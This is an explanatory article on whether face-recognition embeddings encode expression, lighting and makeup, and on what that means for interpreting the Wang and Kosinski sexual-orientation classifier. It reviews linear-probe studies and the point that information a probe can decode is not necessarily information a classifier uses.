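# Whether feature attributions can be trusted when expression, lighting and makeup can be read from a face classifier's representations

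## What was claimed about the face classifier, and why was it doubted?

A face classifier is a computer program that takes a photograph of a face and predicts a label for the person, such as a name, an age or a political affiliation. Most face classifiers now use artificial neural networks, which are long series of calculations with numerical settings. A computer adjusts these settings using many example photographs until the predictions are accurate. The resulting network outputs only a label, not the reason for it, so two researchers can agree on how often a classifier is right and still disagree about which property of the photographs makes it right, such as the shape of the jaw or the lighting.

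Researchers often use feature attributions in such disagreements. These are scores intended to measure how much each part of the input mattered to the output. Drawn over the photograph in colour, they form a heat map. The map shows which places scored highly, but one place on a face can hold several kinds of information. A bright patch over the mouth is equally consistent with the shape of the lips, lipstick and a smile. A heat map's usefulness therefore depends on which kinds of information reach the classifier.

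That question became pressing with a Stanford University study that circulated in September 2017 and appeared in a psychology journal the following year. In *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, Wang and Kosinski (2018) reported that a simple classifier could distinguish photographs of gay people from photographs of straight people more accurately than human judges could. They presented the result as a warning about privacy. They also concluded that gay and straight people differ to some degree in facial structure, and they linked the difference to prenatal hormone theory, which attributes sexual orientation to hormone exposure in the womb.

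The study's warning hardly depends on which property of a photograph the classifier uses. A hostile government could exploit a difference in grooming as easily as a difference in bone, as Howard (2017), a data scientist and co-founder of the deep-learning school fast.ai, pointed out in an early review of the study. Wang and Kosinski have since made the same point. But the property used matters a great deal for the study's conclusion about faces. If the classifier worked from smiles, cosmetics and camera habits, its accuracy would be evidence about how people present themselves on a dating site, not about the shape of their faces.

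### From photograph to prediction

Wang and Kosinski took their photographs from a dating website and used the partner preference on each profile as the label. By Howard's account, they began with about five pictures each of some 70,000 people. They used face-detection software to find and crop the faces, and discarded pictures that showed several people, an unclear face or a head turned away from the camera. Paid online workers then removed faces they judged not adult or not white. This left 35,326 photographs.

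The dispute centers on the next step. Wang and Kosinski passed each picture through an existing face-recognition network, VGG-Face, instead of training their own. Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman had built VGG-Face at the University of Oxford to tell one person from another, and described it in *Deep Face Recognition* (2015). Its training set held 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 people, according to *Average Biased ReLU Based CNN Descriptor for Improved Face Retrieval* (2018), a later paper that reuses the network. *Finding your Lookalike* (2018), a paper on facial resemblance, describes how such a network becomes a general-purpose tool. VGG-Face has eleven layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the layer before it. During training, the last layer produces one score for every person in the training set, and the computer adjusts all the layers so that the right person gets the highest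 score. After training, the user removes the last layer and keeps the output of the layer before it.

VGG-Face turns an image into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding. Two photographs of the same person should produce similar embeddings, which lets the software recognise people whose photographs were not in its training data. No single number in the list represents a simple feature such as the length of the nose.

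The remaining steps are ordinary statistics. Singular value decomposition, a standard method of compression, replaces the 4,096 numbers with 500 new ones. Each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones, and the method picks the weights so that the 500 preserve as much as possible of the variation among the photographs. It does not use the labels, and it does not distinguish variation in bone structure from variation in lighting. The 500 numbers, z₁ to z₅₀₀, then go into a logistic regression, which computes a score

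s = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅₀₀z₅₀₀

and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). To find the weights, the regression looks for values that predict the known labels well, subject to a LASSO penalty: a charge proportional to |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₅₀₀|. The charge pushes many weights to exactly zero, which makes the regression less likely to fit accidents of the sample. A simple classifier that predicts a label from embeddings in this way is a readout.

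Since the compression and the score are both weighted sums, the score is a weighted sum of the original 4,096 numbers. The readout therefore amounts to a single direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the further an embedding lies along that direction, the higher the score. This gives an exact meaning to the phrase "the classifier puts weight on smiling". It means that a smile, with all else equal, shifts a person's embedding at least partly along the readout's direction and so changes the score. A shift at right angles to that direction leaves the score unchanged, however large the shift is.

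Wang and Kosinski tested their classifier on photographs that had not been used to fit its weights. It reached an AUC of .81 for men and .71 for women from a single image, and .91 and .83 from five images per person. The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives .5. Newspapers mistook the figures for the share of people whom the program would label correctly. As an illustration, the researchers used the five-image classifier to rank 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. Nine of the ten highest-scoring men were gay. So were 47 of the top 100, compared with 7 per cent of all 1,000, but the other 53 were straight.

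Human judges shown the same kind of photographs reached .61 for men and .54 for women. Howard objected that the comparison was unfair, because the regression had learned from thousands of labelled examples and the judges had none. Regardless of how it compares with humans, the classifier scored well above chance, and the argument since has mostly been about what produced its scores.

### Why a recognition network looked like a safeguard

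A photograph from a dating site shows lighting, expression, pose, glasses and makeup as well as the face. These are nuisance cues, properties of the photograph or of the moment that the classifier is not supposed to rely on. Stable structure means the properties of a face that stay the same from photograph to photograph, such as the shape of the jaw. Wang and Kosinski knew that nuisance cues could produce a spurious result, and they wrote that using the numbers from VGG-Face would help to "minimize the role" of transient features.

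The claim is plausible because a network learning to recognise people has to give the same name to a woman smiling in sunlight and the same woman frowning under a lamp. The differences between the two pictures don't help to identify her, and they can lead the network to mistake her for someone else who was photographed smiling in sunlight. Training adjusts the network's settings to make such mistakes rarer. Over millions of photographs, this should gradually remove the effect of lighting and expression on the output and leave the effect of features that stay the same from one picture of a person to the next.

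Training the network and the readout separately also supports the Stanford claim. The Oxford group trained VGG-Face on celebrities for a purpose unrelated to sexual orientation, so the network could not have learned some peculiarity of how straight men frame their pictures on one dating site. Only the readout was trained on the orientation labels, and it can only reweight numbers the network already produces. The Stanford design is plainly more cautious than training a network from scratch on the dating photographs, because such a network could have learned to use anything in the pixels that correlated with the label.

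However, the argument applies only to features that vary among photographs of the same person. A man who has worn a beard for ten years has it in nearly all his pictures, and a woman who never uses eye makeup is without it in nearly all of hers. Such habits help a network tell people apart, so training for recognition doesn't push the network to discard them and may well reward keeping them. Its embeddings could therefore be unaffected by anything that changes from one photograph of a person to the next and still encode that person's grooming habits.

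Wang and Kosinski's accounts differ on how much the safeguard achieved. The abstract of the journal article lists both fixed features, such as nose shape, and transient ones, such as grooming style, among those the classifier employed. In *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in March 2022, Kosinski and Wang make the stronger claim that their models "were specifically trained to focus on fixed facial features". Taken literally, this is false, because the Oxford group trained the network on names, and no label marked a feature as fixed or transient. Training on names might be expected to produce a preference for fixed features, but whether it did has to be measured. In the next sentences of the note, Kosinski and Wang more carefully claim to have reduced the risk that the classifier would find superficial differences.

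The same note contains evidence that the classifier picked up some transient features. When the researchers averaged the faces rated most likely to be gay or straight, the composites differed in jaw, nose and forehead, but also in makeup and expression. The women rated as lesbian wore less eye makeup and smiled less than those rated as straight. The composites for straight men and for lesbians also had a shadow on the forehead, and inspection of the individual photographs showed that it came from baseball caps. The scores were therefore correlated with smiles, makeup and headgear in this set of photographs. This is hard to reconcile with a network that represents only facial structure, though it does not establish that smiles or caps changed the scores, since people who differ in these respects may also differ in jaw shape.

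### Three claims of different strength

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one. The strongest is that the embedding excludes nuisance cues, so that no one could work out from its 4,096 numbers whether the person was smiling or how the face was lit. If this were true, no classifier built on VGG-Face could use such cues, whatever weights its readout had.

A more modest claim is that the readout gives nuisance cues little weight. This can be true even if the embedding contains a lot of information about smiles, as long as the direction the regression learned is roughly at right angles to the shifts that smiles produce. Because the claim depends on one set of weights fitted to one set of photographs, it has to be checked for every new readout, and a general description of VGG-Face cannot establish it.

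A separate claim is that structure alone is enough to predict the label, meaning that a classifier given only stable structure would still beat chance. This could be true even if the Stanford readout relied heavily on makeup, because a classifier may use an easy cue and neglect a harder one that would also have worked. Even a weak effect would support the claim. An AUC of .55 from structure alone would do so, but would leave most of the reported .81 to be explained by something else.

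The conclusion about faces needs only the last of these three claims, that structure suffices. However, the argument from VGG-Face's training starts from exclusion, or something close to it. If the embedding holds little apart from structure, the readout has little else to use, so its accuracy must come from structure. If exclusion fails, this argument no longer supports the other two claims, and they need evidence of their own.

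The agreement between prenatal hormone theory and Kosinski and Wang's composites cannot show whether the classifier relies on face shape or grooming, although they call it perhaps the most important reason to trust the classifier. As they state it, the theory predicts gender-atypical preferences as well as face shape, and they count grooming and clothing among the signs of gender atypicality. A classifier that worked entirely from eye makeup would therefore agree with the theory about as well as one that worked from jaw shape.

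### White's test and Kosinski's reply

Within days of the study's release, Tom White, a researcher at Victoria University, directly tested the claim that VGG-Face excludes details such as expression. Vincent (2017) reported in a Verge article, *The invention of AI ‘gaydar’ could be the start of something*, what White said on Twitter and by email. He had used VGG-Face to tell neutral faces from happy ones, and to tell apart different poses and background colours. Howard, writing a week before Vincent, gave an AUC of .92 for happy against neutral faces and .96 for happy against sad.

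For such a test, researchers compute the embeddings of photographs whose expression is known, fit a classifier that predicts expression from the embeddings alone, and try it on new photographs. If it beats chance, the embeddings must carry information about expression, because the classifier had no other source. When the classifier is a linear model, such as a logistic regression, it is called a linear probe, and a property that it can predict on new examples better than chance is called linearly decodable. Linear probes are especially relevant here because the Stanford readout is itself linear. A logistic regression might be unable to use a property that only a nonlinear function could extract from the embeddings, but it can use a linearly decodable one, provided that the information is preserved in the compression to 500 numbers.

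The embedding can retain information about expression and background partly because the network's last layer, which users remove, can ignore it. That layer computes 2,622 scores, one per person, each a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in the embedding. The embedding can therefore vary in at least 4,096 − 2,622 = 1,474 independent directions without changing any score. Differences along those directions can reflect a smile or a blue wall without affecting which person the network names, so training, which penalizes wrong names, does not penalize them. The argument from invariance is therefore sound for the network's final names but much less secure for the embedding, which is what Wang and Kosinski used. The algebra shows only that the embedding has room for nuisance cues, but White's result indicates that VGG-Face's embedding does contain some.

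Neither Vincent nor Howard mentions which photographs White used or how many, what kind of classifier it was, or whether the same people were used to fit and test it. Howard's comparison of the .92 for happy faces with the .91 for gay men, which implied that the network was better at the first task, means little because the two figures come from different photographs and from tasks of different difficulty, and the .91 required five pictures of each man. These details hardly matter for the claim of exclusion, which implies an AUC of about .5, far below .92.

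Howard was right that White's figures contradict the idea that VGG-Face registers only lasting features, but the figures do not show that using it was no help. To "minimize" the role of transient features could mean only that VGG-Face retains less of them than the raw photograph does, or less than a network trained for some other purpose. Testing that would require applying the same probe to the embeddings and to the alternative, and neither report describes such a comparison.

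Kosinski's answer, which Vincent printed, was that VGG-Face "tends to put very little weight on transient facial features". He granted that facial hair and makeup could play a part but held that facial structure mattered more. This retreats from the claim that VGG-Face excludes transient features to the claim that it gives them little weight. The retreat is reasonable, but the weights that matter are in the readout, not in VGG-Face. The regression set them afterwards, using labels that were not used to train VGG-Face. If smiling helps to predict the label in a set of dating photographs, and the composites suggest that it might, a regression can give it a large weight regardless of how much smiling matters for recognizing celebrities.

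A stronger version of the reply takes "little weight" to mean that transient features account for only a small part of the variation among embeddings. The compression to 500 numbers keeps the directions of greatest variation and drops the rest, so a faint cue might not survive it. Unless the analyst first rescaled the 500 numbers to equal spread, a faint cue that did survive would need a large weight to affect the score, and the LASSO penalty discourages large weights. Both effects would support Kosinski. Their strength depends on how faint the cues were in the dating photographs, which neither side reported measuring. White's figures don't measure it either, because a probe can detect a faint cue as long as it is regular.

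The cues in White's test also differ in how much they could have affected the Stanford result. Wang and Kosinski removed faces that were not looking at the camera, which narrowed the range of poses, and cropped away most of the background. They did nothing similar for expression, and the proportion of smiling faces differed between the groups. Of the cues White decoded, expression is therefore the one the Stanford readout had the most opportunity to use. The test doesn't show whether the readout did use it, because White examined only the embedding.

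The test does not show whether facial structure alone is enough to predict the label. An embedding can encode both smiles and jaw shape, and a successful probe for smiles does not show how well jaw shape predicts anything. Wang and Kosinski had separate evidence on structure from a classifier that received only the outline of the face, though critics have argued that camera angle can also change the outline. *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019) confirmed on 20,910 new dating photographs that the label is predictable, but left open how much of the prediction comes from the shape of the face and how much from grooming, presentation and lifestyle.

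## Do face-recognition networks keep expression, lighting and makeup?

Tom White's test suggested that VGG-Face keeps information about expression, but the published accounts omit most of his method. Other researchers have since documented similar tests on a range of face-recognition networks, and found clear information about head pose and expression in the embeddings. The results for lighting are weaker. The results for makeup look strong, but the effect of makeup is hard to separate from that of the person's sex.

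### What training on identity asks for

Li (2024), in *Reconstruction meets Recognition*, a doctoral thesis on face embeddings, describes them as designed to capture only identity. Training pursues that aim indirectly. The computer calculates a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from what its designers want, and adjusts the settings to reduce it. One common version, the triplet loss, uses three photographs: *a* and *p* show the same person, and *n* shows someone else. If D is the distance between two embeddings and m is a fixed safety margin, the loss is

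max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + m)

Suppose a woman looks neutral in *a* and smiles in *p*, and the margin is 0.2. Her two embeddings lie 0.3 apart, and the stranger's lies 1.0 away from *a*. The sum is 0.3 − 1.0 + 0.2 = −0.5, so the loss is zero. Her smile has shifted the embedding by 0.3, but with zero loss the computer has no reason to shrink that shift. If the stranger's embedding were only 0.4 away, the loss would be 0.1 and the computer would adjust the network. Training therefore reduces the effect of a smile only where the smile risks confusing two people. Other losses, including those that score names, never reach exactly zero, but they also change the network less once the right person scores well above the others.

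Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, measured how far apart trained networks place photographs of the same person and of different people. They used LFW, a standard collection of about 13,000 photographs. In one version of ArcFace, a widely used recognition network, the average distance was 0.29 for photographs of the same person and 1.00 for photographs of different people. In FaceNet, an older network with a different distance scale, the averages were 0.67 and 1.38. ArcFace judges whether two photographs show the same person with 99.9 per cent accuracy, and FaceNet with 98.5 per cent. Yet photographs of one person are still nearly a third as far apart as photographs of different people in ArcFace, and almost half as far apart in FaceNet. Both networks therefore retain some of the differences between photographs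 of the same person, although the cues responsible can't be identified from these distances.

Some of the attributes that ordinary identity training leaves in the embeddings evidently make recognition worse. *The Good, the Better, and the Best* (2026) added a second objective to identity training that forced the embeddings to unlearn attributes unrelated to identity. The resulting network recognised people better than one whose training ignored those attributes.

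### Probes for head pose and expression

*Face and Image Representation in Deep CNN Features* (Parde, Castillo and colleagues, 2017) applied linear probes to the embeddings of two face-recognition networks, using 24,502 photographs and video frames of 500 people. The probes estimated how far a head was turned to the side to within about 9 degrees, on a scale from 0 (facing the camera) to 90 (profile). They distinguished still photographs from video frames with 87.1 and 93.3 per cent accuracy for the two networks respectively, and level faces from faces tilted up or down with 77.0 and 71.5 per cent accuracy.

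The researchers reported these figures without chance levels, which are especially important for the last two. Most faces in the collection were roughly level, so a program that always answered "level" would also have been right most of the time. The researchers also split the images at random, which put the same people, and possibly frames of the same video, in both the fitting and test sets. This could have made the still-or-video test easier. The estimate of sideways turn is more convincing, because a probe can't get an angle right just by recognising the person.

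Colón, Castillo and O’Toole (2021), in *Facial expression is retained in deep networks trained for face identification*, ran a stricter test. Their photographs showed 58 actors, each posing seven expressions from five angles in two sessions. Every actor made every expression equally often, so identity gave no clue to the expression. The recognition network had been trained on 5.7 million images. The researchers trained each linear probe on photographs from one angle and tested it on the other angles, using an actor absent from its training photographs. Chance accuracy was 14.3 per cent. The probes correctly classified 76.8 per cent of happy faces and 42.0 per cent of fearful ones, with the other five expressions in between, and did about equally well at every angle.

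Posed expressions are probably stronger than those in many everyday snapshots, though people also pose for dating photographs. Colón and colleagues also found that turning the head changed an embedding more than changing the expression did. Expression still affected this network's embeddings consistently enough for a linear probe to detect it in people it had not been trained on.

### What a probe's score has to beat

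A probe can detect a smile in a network's representations even if training contributed nothing to the result, because the smile is already in the photograph and almost any transformation of the pixels preserves some trace of it. To test whether training matters, researchers can fit the same probe to the raw pixels and to the outputs of an untrained network, which has the same design but random settings. If the probe does better on the trained network than on both of these, training has made the cue easier to read. If it does worse, training has hidden the cue at least partly, even if the probe still beats chance.

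Schwartz, O'Nell and colleagues (2023) made both comparisons in *Challenging the Classical View*. They trained a small network to recognise 1,503 people from 28,709 celebrity photographs, then froze it and fitted a linear layer to its outputs to predict the seven expressions. The test photographs came from the same actor collection that Colón and colleagues used. They fitted the linear layer to two viewing angles and tested it on a third, and repeated the experiment with ten random starting points.

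Expression could be read from the identity-trained network with 44.4 per cent accuracy, against a chance level of about 14 per cent. Raw pixels gave 20.4 per cent and the untrained network 16.5 per cent. Within the trained network, accuracy rose from 17.6 per cent at the first layer to 44.4 per cent after the last block of layers. Training this network to recognise people therefore made expression much easier to read, even though the training used no expression labels.

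A network of the same design, trained only to classify photographs of land use and with no faces in its training data, reached 33.0 per cent. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning to process images in general, with training on faces adding the rest. But the land-use network was trained on far fewer pictures, so the difference between the two networks doesn't isolate the effect of face training.

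Schwartz and colleagues explain the result by suggesting that the two tasks help each other. A network has to separate the effects of expression from those of identity to avoid mistaking a smile for a difference between people, and it can do this without discarding either. To check this, they compared the main directions in which embeddings varied between people with those in which they varied between expressions. The two sets of directions were closer to perpendicular at deeper layers. The land-use network showed the same trend more weakly.

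Two features of the experiment limit how far the result extends. The network was weak. It used grey images of 48 by 48 pixels and named the right person in only 26.5 per cent of test photographs, although chance was 0.06 per cent. The change of angle also put the raw pixels at a disadvantage, because the mouth moves to a different part of the picture when the head turns. If all the faces were turned to the camera, as most were in the Stanford study, pixels might do considerably better and training might appear to add less.

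Training can't have created information about the smile. By the data processing inequality, a theorem discussed in *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?* (Dhar, Bansal and colleagues, 2019), no calculation on data can increase the information the data carry about something else. Training can change how simple a calculation is needed to extract that information, which is what matters for a linear readout such as the one in the Stanford study.

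Studies of single units, the individual numbers that a network computes along the way, also need untrained networks for comparison. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* examined 100 networks with random settings. On average, about 250 of the 43,264 units in one late layer responded more strongly to faces than to other images. Finding a unit that responds to some property is therefore weak evidence that training produced the response.

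The most direct published evidence about VGG-Face comes from *Emerged human-like facial expression representation in a deep convolutional neural network* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which found units in the network that respond selectively to particular expressions. A summary on a co-author's website, *Human-like facial experession in DCNN*, adds that such units also exist in a randomised copy of VGG-Face and in a network of the same design trained on objects. Only the units in the face-trained version behaved in a human-like way, for example by confusing expressions as people do. This agrees with White's finding that VGG-Face registers expression, but it doesn't establish how well a linear probe would read expression from the 4,096 numbers that Wang and Kosinski used.

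Probes need one more check because they can memorise labels. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who study language models, proposed control tasks to test for this. They gave each word in a vocabulary a random label and trained the usual probe to predict it. Since the labels were random, the probe could succeed only by memorising which label went with each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

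The counterpart for faces would be to assign each person a random label and test the probe on new photographs of the same people. This would be easy with recognition embeddings, which are designed to identify people. The risk that a probe relies on identity instead of the cue is greatest when the cue is habitual. If a woman wears lipstick in nearly all her pictures, a probe fitted to some of them can predict lipstick in the rest from her identity. Researchers can prevent this by testing on people who were not in the probe's training data, or by using photographs in which everyone shows every state of the cue equally often, and Colón and colleagues did both.

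### Training does not treat all cues alike

Dhar and colleagues found that recognition training made head pose less readable in two much larger networks, so the Boston College result may not apply to every nuisance cue. They measured expressivity, their term for an estimate of how much an embedding reveals about an attribute. To estimate it, they trained a second neural network to distinguish genuine pairs of embeddings and attribute values from shuffled ones. The more the embeddings reveal about the attribute, the more easily the second network can tell the pairs apart.

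In one of the networks, expressivity for sideways head turn fell from 1.13 after 25,000 training steps to 0.59 after 200,000, while expressivity for age and sex fell much less. The argument from invariance predicts this, because pose changes from picture to picture, while a person's age changes slowly and their sex usually stays the same. But head turn remained fairly readable, since the error of a simple linear model predicting it rose only from 9.4 to 11.7 degrees over the same period.

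Diniz and Schwartz (2020), in *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, tested how well 40 attributes could be predicted from each layer of another type of recognition network. They used CelebA, which has more than 200,000 celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick". Their probe compressed each layer's output to eight numbers and then drew curved boundaries between the classes, so it was not purely linear. The best layer gave 90.4 per cent accuracy for smiling, 92.1 for lipstick and 98.3 for glasses. Retraining the networks specifically to predict the attributes raised these figures only slightly, to 91.3, 93.7 and 99.5 per cent.

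Users normally take their embeddings from near the end of the network, but the best layer may be an earlier one. For several attributes that vary among pictures of one person, accuracy fell in deeper layers. Diniz and Schwartz conclude that the deeper layers are more robust to brightness, blur and the pose of the mouth. They suggest that hats and glasses score highly because many people in the training photographs have favourite accessories, which the network can use to recognise them.

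The fall in readability for mouth pose seems to conflict with the rise for expression in the Boston College network. The amount of training may explain part of the difference. In both of Dhar and colleagues' networks, pose, age and sex became more readable early in training and less readable later. The Boston College network is small and still misidentifies most people, so its training may have stopped near that peak. This is a conjecture, because Dhar and colleagues did not measure expression, and Schwartz and colleagues did not track readability during training. Colón and colleagues' network was large and highly accurate and still kept expression, but they had no untrained version to compare it with.

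### The case that stable features come first

Leroy and colleagues provide some of the better evidence for the Stanford side. For each of the 40 CelebA labels, they measured how much it varied among photographs of the same person and how strongly it affected the distances between different people's embeddings. The two quantities were negatively correlated in all five networks, with coefficients between −0.57 and −0.66. Labels that rarely change for a given person, such as "male" or "bald", tended to affect these distances more than labels that change often, such as "smiling".

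According to Leroy and colleagues, *Understanding Deep Face Representation via Attribute Recovery* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs face images from embeddings and then measures how important each attribute is in the representation. In the recognition networks, the jawline and facial proportions ranked above expression and head pose. This supports Kosinski's reply to White that transient features carry little weight in such networks. But expression can rank below jaw shape and still be easy to read, so the result is compatible with Colón and colleagues' 76.8 per cent for happy faces.

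Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Identity*, seem at first to contradict this ranking. They tried to predict 113 attributes from FaceNet and ArcFace embeddings and found accessories, beards and hairstyles easier to predict than the shape of the face. On CelebA photographs, the balanced accuracy with FaceNet embeddings was 97.3 per cent for glasses but only 63.4 per cent for "oval face" and 71.7 per cent for "pointy nose". Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on faces with and without the attribute, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

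Label quality probably explains much of the contrast. People agree more easily on whether someone is wearing glasses than on whether a face is oval. Even the networks that Diniz and Schwartz retrained for these attributes reached only 73.7 per cent for "oval face" and 76.6 per cent for "pointy nose". A low score for a vague label therefore doesn't show that the embedding lacks information about face shape.

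### Lighting and blur

Terhörst and colleagues concluded that their probe could not reliably predict lighting or blur, but their standard was demanding. They called an attribute hardly predictable if balanced accuracy stayed below 90 per cent even on the half of the photographs where the probe was most confident. On LFW, balanced accuracy was 76.0 per cent for harsh lighting and 78.3 per cent for flash with FaceNet embeddings, and 61.3 and 58.3 per cent with ArcFace embeddings. For blur on CelebA, it was 74.3 per cent with FaceNet and 68.2 per cent with ArcFace.

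Someone worried about privacy may well consider 76 per cent unreliable, but it is well above 50 per cent, which counts against the claim that embeddings exclude lighting. The evidence is limited, because only 62 of the test photographs had harsh lighting and the LFW labels originally came from an automatic classifier. The probe was a neural network with several layers, so its scores don't establish that lighting is linearly decodable. Terhörst and colleagues also caution that a probe may fail even when the information is there, because its form is too complex for the probe or because the researchers had too few examples.

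That caution also applies to their finding that ArcFace embeddings were harder to read than FaceNet ones. The gap was large on LFW, even for attributes that ArcFace certainly encodes. The probe identified sex from ArcFace embeddings with 98.4 per cent accuracy on CelebA but only 83.9 per cent on LFW, where it had far fewer photographs to learn from. The gap was smaller on CelebA, where the probe identified smiling with 80.1 per cent accuracy from FaceNet embeddings and 71.7 per cent from ArcFace ones. Some cues probably are harder to read from ArcFace embeddings, but the difference is smaller than the LFW results suggest.

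An experiment by Leroy and colleagues helps to explain why lighting is harder to read than pose. They used an image generator to create 40 artificial people and vary their pictures one attribute at a time. For each picture they recorded the direction in which the change moved the embedding, as an arrow v of length one. They then averaged

1 − v · v′

over pairs of similar pictures of the same person, where v · v′ is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The average is 0 if the change always moves the embedding the same way, and about 1 if the directions are unrelated. A linear probe looks along a single direction, so it works best on a cue with a low value.

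The values were highest for contrast and illumination and lowest for head angle and age, so the networks had scrambled the effect of lighting more thoroughly than the effect of turning the head. FaceNet had lower values than ArcFace for every attribute, which agrees with Terhörst and colleagues' results. But the measure doesn't reflect how far each change moves the embedding, so it can't show which attribute accounts for more of the variation.

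### Decoding embeddings without attribute labels

A probe is fitted to one labelled cue at a time. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) used a more general method in *Unmasking Face Embeddings*. They computed two embeddings of each face photograph, one from a recognition network and one from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with written descriptions. They then calculated the single linear transformation that best converts the recognition embeddings into the CLIP embeddings. This step uses no labels for smiles or glasses and changes neither network.

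After the conversion, they could search recognition embeddings with phrases such as "a person wearing eyeglasses" or "a smiling young woman with blond hair". They scored each search by how high the matching faces ranked, with 1 as a perfect score. On CelebA, the best recognition network reached 0.54, almost as good as the 0.56 for CLIP's own embeddings. A random transformation gave 0.20.

Rubab and colleagues also used image generators to produce faces from converted embeddings. On average, these faces matched the original photographs on 76 to 83 per cent of seven attributes, including expression, glasses and beard, compared with about 60 per cent for random transformations. A fixed linear transformation can't add information about the person in a particular photograph, so the recognition embeddings must already have contained the information behind the improvement. The averages don't show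 how much of the success came from expression and how much from easier attributes such as sex. The generators may also fill in details that usually go together, such as a beard on a male face.

### Why the evidence on makeup is thin

On CelebA, Terhörst and colleagues' probe reached 90.1 per cent for heavy makeup from FaceNet embeddings and 88.7 per cent from ArcFace. For lipstick it reached 92.8 and 91.4 per cent, close to the figure Diniz and Schwartz obtained from their best layer. But very few men in CelebA wear makeup or lipstick, and a person's sex can be read almost perfectly from the same embeddings, so a probe could score well on makeup by detecting sex alone.

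A probe can score well on lipstick using only information about sex. Suppose a sample contains 50 men, none of whom wears lipstick, and 50 women, 40 of whom do. A probe that answers "lipstick" for every woman and "no lipstick" for every man is right about all 40 wearers and 50 of the 60 non-wearers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of 100 and 83 per cent, is about 92 per cent. The proportions in CelebA may differ, but an embedding can produce scores of this size without encoding the makeup itself.

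This is a serious gap for the Stanford study. Wang and Kosinski compared women with women, so it matters whether differences in makeup among women can be read from an embedding. To find out, researchers would have to fit and test a probe on women only, or compare photographs of the same women with and without makeup. The CelebA labels also don't single out eye makeup, the kind that differed between the Stanford composites. The makeup scores come from FaceNet, ArcFace, and Diniz and Schwartz's networks, not from VGG-Face.

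The table gives the main probe results. Where it lists two figures from Terhörst and colleagues, the first is for FaceNet and the second for ArcFace.

| Cue | Network | Result | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head turned sideways | Two networks from 2017 | Within about 9 degrees | No chance level given | Parde and colleagues |
| Head turned sideways | Large network, early and late in training | Error rose from 9.4 to 11.7 degrees | No chance level given | Dhar and colleagues |
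| Seven expressions | Large network | 42.0% (fearful) to 76.8% (happy) | Chance 14.3% | Colón and colleagues |
| Seven expressions | Small network | 44.4% | Untrained 16.5%, pixels 20.4%, chance about 14% | Schwartz and colleagues |
| Smiling | FaceNet, ArcFace | 80.1%, 71.7% | Chance 50% | Terhörst and colleagues |
| Glasses | FaceNet, ArcFace | 97.3%, 90.6% | Chance 50% | Terhörst and colleagues |
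| Harsh lighting | FaceNet, ArcFace | 76.0%, 61.3% | Chance 50%; few examples | Terhörst and colleagues |
| Blur | FaceNet, ArcFace | 74.3%, 68.2% | Chance 50% | Terhörst and colleagues |
| Heavy makeup | FaceNet, ArcFace | 90.1%, 88.7% | Chance 50%; sex alone could give a high score | Terhörst and colleagues |
| Lipstick | Best layer of a recognition network | 92.1% | 93.7% after retraining for attributes; sex alone could give a high score | Diniz and Schwartz |

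## If a cue can be read from the embedding, must the classifier use it?

Linear probes can read head pose and expression from the embeddings of several face-recognition networks. The Stanford readout is also a linear model trained on such embeddings, but it need not have relied on expression, because it was trained on different labels from the probes and so learned different weights. Its weights are those that best predict the partner preference on a dating profile, rather than smiling, and they may hardly respond to the differences between embeddings that reveal a smile.

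### Information that is present but unused

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they train linear classifiers on brain scans to predict what a person is looking at. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue against the "decoder's dictum", the assumption that successful decoding is strong evidence of what the brain activity represents. A classifier, they point out, can exploit any difference between two sets of scans, including differences the brain doesn't use in its own processing. For example, the brain area V5 specialises in motion, while fewer than half of the cells in V1, an earlier visual area, respond to it. Yet in one study they cite, classifiers decoded motion from V1 with 86 per cent accuracy and from V5 with only 65 per cent.

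Part of this criticism doesn't apply to face classifiers. Neuroscientists rarely know how one brain region uses the activity of another, so a linear classifier is only a stand-in for that unknown process. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* makes the related point that the amount of information potentially available depends on the decoding method. In the Stanford study, the classifier that uses the embedding is known and is linear, like the probe, so only its weights are uncertain.

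Research on language offers a cleaner test than brain scans because the researchers control what a network needs to learn. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some on about 70,000 sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help these networks find the answer. They trained others on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. They then fitted probes, which were small neural networks, to tell past from present tense in new sentences.

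The probes did about equally well on both. With one network design, accuracy was 82.8 per cent when tense had been useless in training and 82.9 per cent when it had varied, against a chance level of 50 per cent. Much of the information came from ready-made word embeddings, learned beforehand from a large body of text. When the networks started from random word embeddings, accuracy for tense fell to between 61 and 64 per cent, but was still about the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

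Ravichander and colleagues found the same effect with pure noise. In an artificial task, a network had to decide whether two strings started with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted a *c* at random into half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks whose representations had fewer dimensions kept less information about the *c* and did the task just as well.

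A vision experiment shows that information can be easy to decode from a network without affecting its answer, and can affect the answer even where it is harder to decode. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a network to count objects in simple pictures. The network divides each picture into squares and carries a list of numbers for each square through twelve layers, along with a summary list that it uses to produce the answer. In the last layers, a linear probe could read the total count from the list for an object's square with over 90 per cent accuracy, but replacing that list with one from a picture with a different count did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, yet the same replacement changed the answer.

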